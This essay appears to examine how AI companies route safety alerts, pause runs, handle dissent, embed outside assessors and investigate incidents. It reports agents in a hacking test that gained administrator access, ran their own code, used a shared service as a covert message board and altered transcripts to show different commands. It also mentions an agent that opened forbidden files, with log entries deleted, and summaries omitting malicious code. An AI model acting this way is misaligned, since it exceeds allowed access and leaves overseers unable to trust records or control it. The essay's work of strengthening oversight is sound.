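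Each alert should also go to two people at once. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to top officials. In its first year, the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. This is evidence about the speed of reports, not their honesty. In 1979, the latest year for which she found a detailed description, any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it. A monitor at an AI company could send the alert itself, without going through a gatekeeper.

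If two recipients each wrongly dismissed 20% of serious alerts, and judged them independently, both would dismiss the same alert only 4% of the time. If both worked for an executive who was desperate to launch, they might dismiss the same alerts, and the figure could stay close to 20%. The second recipient should therefore work in a department that isn't responsible for the launch. Each recipient should also record a judgement before seeing the other's. Otherwise, both may assume the other is dealing with the alert, as may have happened among the hundred people at Cruise who knew about the dragging.

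OpenAI has automated part of this step. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Automation gives more power to whoever sets the alert thresholds. A manager tired of being woken could raise the severity that triggers a page, and that one edit would silence hundreds of warnings without anyone having to hide a particular one. A company could make this harder by logging every change with its author and reason, and by requiring approval from someone with no stake in the launch. Outsiders should test the monitors too. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities.

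### Thirty minutes to decide

Under its most important new rule, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. An engineer now needs a reason to let a run continue, whereas before he needed one to stop it. The run with the stray login key would stop at about 11.30 p.m. without depending on anyone's courage.

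The rule might have changed what happened on 27 June, when OpenAI's responders found agents using a shared service as a message board and as a way into the network. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the evening before. They first used that access to run their own code on the service, as far as is confirmed, on 29 June, so a pause might have prevented that.

Two gaps remain, however. OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule for the monitors that read its models' reasoning, but the alert of 27 June came from a network security tool. A responder could also have called the alert false on the grounds that a hacking test should produce hacking. The company needs to define a false alarm, for example as an alert where the agent did not do what the monitor flagged, or where the written instructions for the test allowed it.

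Pausing costs money, and most pauses will be unnecessary. Suppose a company's monitors send 1,000 alerts a year, 10 of them serious. Within 30 minutes, responders correctly dismiss 90% of the 990 harmless alerts, leaving 99, and wrongly dismiss one of the serious alerts, leaving nine. Each pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost time.

| Policy | Pauses | Serious alerts that lead to a pause | Total cost | Cost per serious alert |
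|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless responders dismiss the alert within 30 minutes | 108 | 9 | $2.16 million | $240,000 |
| Pause on every alert | 1,000 | 10 | $20 million | $2 million |

Paying $240,000 to interrupt a serious incident seems reasonable if the alternative could be another Hugging Face incident. Catching the tenth serious alert would take 892 more pauses and cost almost $18 million. That is much harder to justify unless one missed incident could do that much damage. The real figures could be very different. For example, a pause may cost far less than $20,000 if the paused run can resume where it stopped.

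Under the 30-minute rule, 11 of every 12 pauses are unnecessary. An engineer who knows this, and who expects an unnecessary pause to count against him, will pause only if letting a serious incident continue would count against him more than 11 times as much. It probably wouldn't, because he could share that blame with whoever designed the test. Counting unnecessary pauses in appraisals therefore largely defeats the rule.

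Staff therefore need authority to pause without penalty. Hastings-Woodhouse would give it even to the most junior technical staff. One designated colleague would carry out the pause, and would stay away from the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the pause might have to justify it in writing within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

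She points to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it, and to construction sites, where workers may refuse dangerous work. These are precedents rather than trials of the idea. A factory worker can also usually see what is wrong, but the engineer can't see whether a login key is real.

An employee who opposed the launch could abuse this power by pausing run after run. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a weaker version, in which junior staff can only request a pause and a safety team must answer quickly, but she worries that some harms would occur before the team answered. Requiring senior approval after an hour limits how much a saboteur can delay, and a company would soon notice if one person kept stopping runs without being able to say why.

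An amnesty for pausing should not cover everything that led to the alert. Suppose the key was real, and the agent could reach it because a researcher had knowingly switched off a network restriction to save time. He should still face the consequences, even if he was the first to press the button. Aviation regulators similarly waive penalties only for inadvertent violations. The amnesty should protect an engineer who examines an ambiguous alert and makes the wrong call, but not one who marks it "false" without opening it.

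After dozens of needless pauses, tired responders may also start treating "conclusively" as "probably". Drills would reveal this. The State Department practises with simulated CRITIC messages, which it tries to deliver in under ten minutes, and OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. A company could plant 20 realistic fake alerts a year, all apparently serious, without telling responders. If responders dismissed eight, they would probably be missing about four in ten of the real serious alerts too, instead of the one in ten assumed above.

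On Friday morning, the responders establish that the login key was part of the test, and the run resumes at nine, with a night's work lost. Under the punitive chain, the run would have continued overnight, and that would have been the correct decision, as it would be for most alerts like this one. A company can operate that way for years and take its luck as proof that its engineers' judgement is sound.

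### From the tester to the team lead

At the next hand-off, a team lead can remove numbers, details and doubts without writing anything false. In the example of the agent that opened forbidden files, this is how the report lost any mention of the deleted log entries. The remedy is to attach the tester's unedited finding to every summary further up the chain.

The tester's account should be a short statement rather than 200 transcripts. Cruise's staff showed that people can bury a fact by supplying all the evidence without pointing the fact out. The tester might write three sentences and mark the one that must not be removed. The team lead could still call the problem minor in his summary, but anyone above him could read the tester's description of it.

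No trial has tested direct reporting with written findings. The nearest evidence comes from China, where reported air pollution jumped once monitors sent their readings straight to Beijing, but a reading is much harder to reword than a finding. A team lead could also persuade the tester to log the bad runs as setup errors. The company should therefore save the raw record of each run automatically, before anyone classifies it.

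If an AI model writes the summaries instead, they can still leave things out, even though a model has no career to protect. METR and Redwood found that a model's summary of one episode in the Hugging Face attack did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code. An executive therefore needs the tester's finding beside the summary, whether a model or the team lead wrote the summary.

Even the raw record may be unreliable, because agents can tamper with it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such substitutions, all of them small. In October METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour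 as carefully as their most critical security systems. Otherwise, even an honest tester could pass on false information from an altered log.

### From the team lead to the safety group

A team lead can also hide a whole incident by never logging it. The safety group should therefore check a random sample of reports, drawn mostly from the favourable ones, because unfavourable reports attract attention anyway and softened reports nearly always look favourable.

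The economists' model gives a rough idea of how many checks this would take. With the model's starting values, the team lead reports a problem only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. If back-checks were the only way to discover it, the safety group would have to re-check more than a third of all favourable reports. If the penalty for admitting the problem were 2 instead of 10, checking one report in ten would be more than enough. A company that punishes candour less can therefore spend much less on inspectors.

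Back-checks have the best experimental support of these measures, but the evidence comes from Indian factories, where they were only one part of a package. At an AI company, the checker would have to repeat the test and compare the summary with the tester's record. Two honest people may disagree about whether "minor" is a fair description of a problem, so the company should talk through a single disagreement and investigate only if there is a pattern.

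Keeping incident counts out of appraisals removes one reason to hide incidents. Strong evidence shows that people distort numbers their careers depend on, such as counts of workplace deaths in China and waiting times at American veterans' hospitals. The evidence that people become honest again once the target is removed is much weaker, because the hospitals dropped theirs while under investigation, which could itself have made staff more honest. Promising staff that incident counts won't affect their appraisals may not be enough. Staff at companies that ranked them by AI use didn't believe the ranking was harmless, so a company should avoid publishing a league table of incidents.

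If incidents have no consequences, a team may take less care to prevent them, which is the drawback Levitt and Snyder identified in rewarding bad news. The company could address this by judging teams on things that an independent monitor measures, such as how quickly they repair a fault once anyone has found it. It would have to stop penalizing teams for reporting bad news, but it would not have to pay them a bonus for doing so.

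Free reporting will also bring in trivial reports. If a company receives 200 extra reports a year and somebody spends 15 minutes on each, they take 50 hours in total, which is not much. The greater danger is that a serious report gets lost among them. Written triggers help here too, because the safety group can start with the reports that match a severe trigger.

### When the tester thinks the summary is wrong

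Suppose the tester sees the summary of her findings, believes that the deleted log entries should delay the launch, and cannot persuade her team lead. Under most arrangements, she can only complain and hope that someone acts. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel that has to settle the disagreement, not just record it. The closest model for this is a procedure at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants.

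The tester would give her case to a surrogate, a colleague who presents it without naming her. A panel of three would hear it, ideally people who have expertise in the problem and are outside her chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing them from an internal audit team. If the tester thought the panel had not dealt with her concern, she could appeal.

Several American agencies have dissent channels, so the idea is practical, but Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even where an agency forbids it. She offers no figures on whether surrogates reduce that fear. A surrogate also does little to hide who raised a concern if only one person ran the test. The panel could help by reviewing a few randomly chosen launch decisions each quarter, so that a review would not prove that anyone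 had complained. The panel would also have to answer before the launch or have the power to delay it.

Everyone who reports a problem should get a reply, even if the answer is no. The reply should name the person who decided, give the reason, and include the summary as the executive read it. The tester could then see that her six runs had become "minor issues, mitigated", and say so while there was still time. This would take almost no effort, and it would catch a softened report whether the team lead had been frightened, ambitious or in a hurry.

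There is little direct evidence that replies produce more reports. Replies would help most where staff have stopped reporting because it seems pointless, and OpenAI's records suggest this is a real risk. The two employees who warned its executives about poor monitoring were told that the tests had to go ahead, a reply that will not encourage many more warnings.

### From the safety group to the executive

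People at the top of the company can conceal who made a decision and what they knew at the time. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, approve notices to people affected, and allow work to resume. The last of these may matter most. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, while the leaders of the response still did not understand the message board. An official personally responsible for the restart would have had a strong reason to ask how the agents had got in and whether anybody had seen anything like it before.

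An executive who overrules a warning should sign a record with the tester's finding attached, so that she can't say later that nobody told her. The safety group should send that record directly to the board's safety committee, because a committee that hears only from executives learns only what they choose to pass on. The support for this comes mainly from inquiries, in which senior people often knew about a problem and kept it from those who oversaw them.

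### Assessors inside the company

A board can still be too distant, or too friendly, to notice what its executives leave out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team was beginning to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. OpenAI followed in November with its four embedded assessors.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to worrying behaviour, which testers cannot learn by querying the finished model.

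The OpenAI pilots are small. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including their scope and quality. That review could catch a company choosing tests that its models will pass, which neither back-checks nor attached findings would reveal.

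OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement does not meet the promise.

An assessor who depends on a company's goodwill also has reason to fear losing it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR went further and took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face attack, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But its investigators admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgement calls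 during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

This admission is unusually good evidence about intermediaries because the investigators wrote it at the time, about themselves, when they could easily have said nothing. OpenAI did not employ them and could not dismiss them, yet the prospect of losing access still affected what they wrote. Paying assessors from a common fund and assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would reduce the pressure, although few qualified assessors are available.

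Companies object that outsiders may leak secrets. Anthropic says that some of its safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside assessors are also targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for accessing public models, though it believes the attackers did not reach anything sensitive. An on-site environment, which OpenAI's pilot includes, reduces this risk because documents can stay in the building.

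The company will also want to remove secrets from whatever the assessors publish, and it could use this to remove embarrassing material too. METR agreed that OpenAI could redact non-public information from its report, but METR would state at the top whether anything important to its conclusions had been removed without acknowledgment in the text. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. These rights make it harder for a company to hide problems, while still protecting its secrets.

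Staff need equally clear rules about what they may tell an assessor. A tester who has followed the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals will hesitate before speaking to METR, whichever side is right. A one-page list of permitted subjects would reassure her more than a general promise of openness.

None of this helps if executives ignore the assessors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A company could commit to answering each serious finding in writing before launching the model.

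### After something goes wrong

If an incident still happens, the company will have its own account of the cause and many reasons to prefer it. In July 2026 METR called for AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against human intentions, and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents across the industry, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

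Under METR's proposal, investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the company's planned fix would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts.

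The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of this. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not run the main model. Their report says the agreed period began on 26 June, not on 7 July as the press reported, so it included the alert that on-call staff set aside. But nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit.

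METR's questions are mostly about why a model misbehaved. An investigator should also ask who noticed first, whom they told, and what they thought would happen to them if they stopped the run. The access to staff that METR wants would let investigators ask these questions. A few interviews in August 2026 might have settled whether anyone on call had been afraid.

Fortune (2026) reports Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The magazine calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. An investigator with that power would not need the company's invitation, and so would not have to worry about being invited back.

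Compulsion works better on documents than on people. An engineer who fears that his answers will end his career can say he doesn't remember. An AI regulator could follow the example of aviation, where pilots report to NASA. It could separate the people who interview staff from those who impose penalties, and bar the second group from using what the first group hears.
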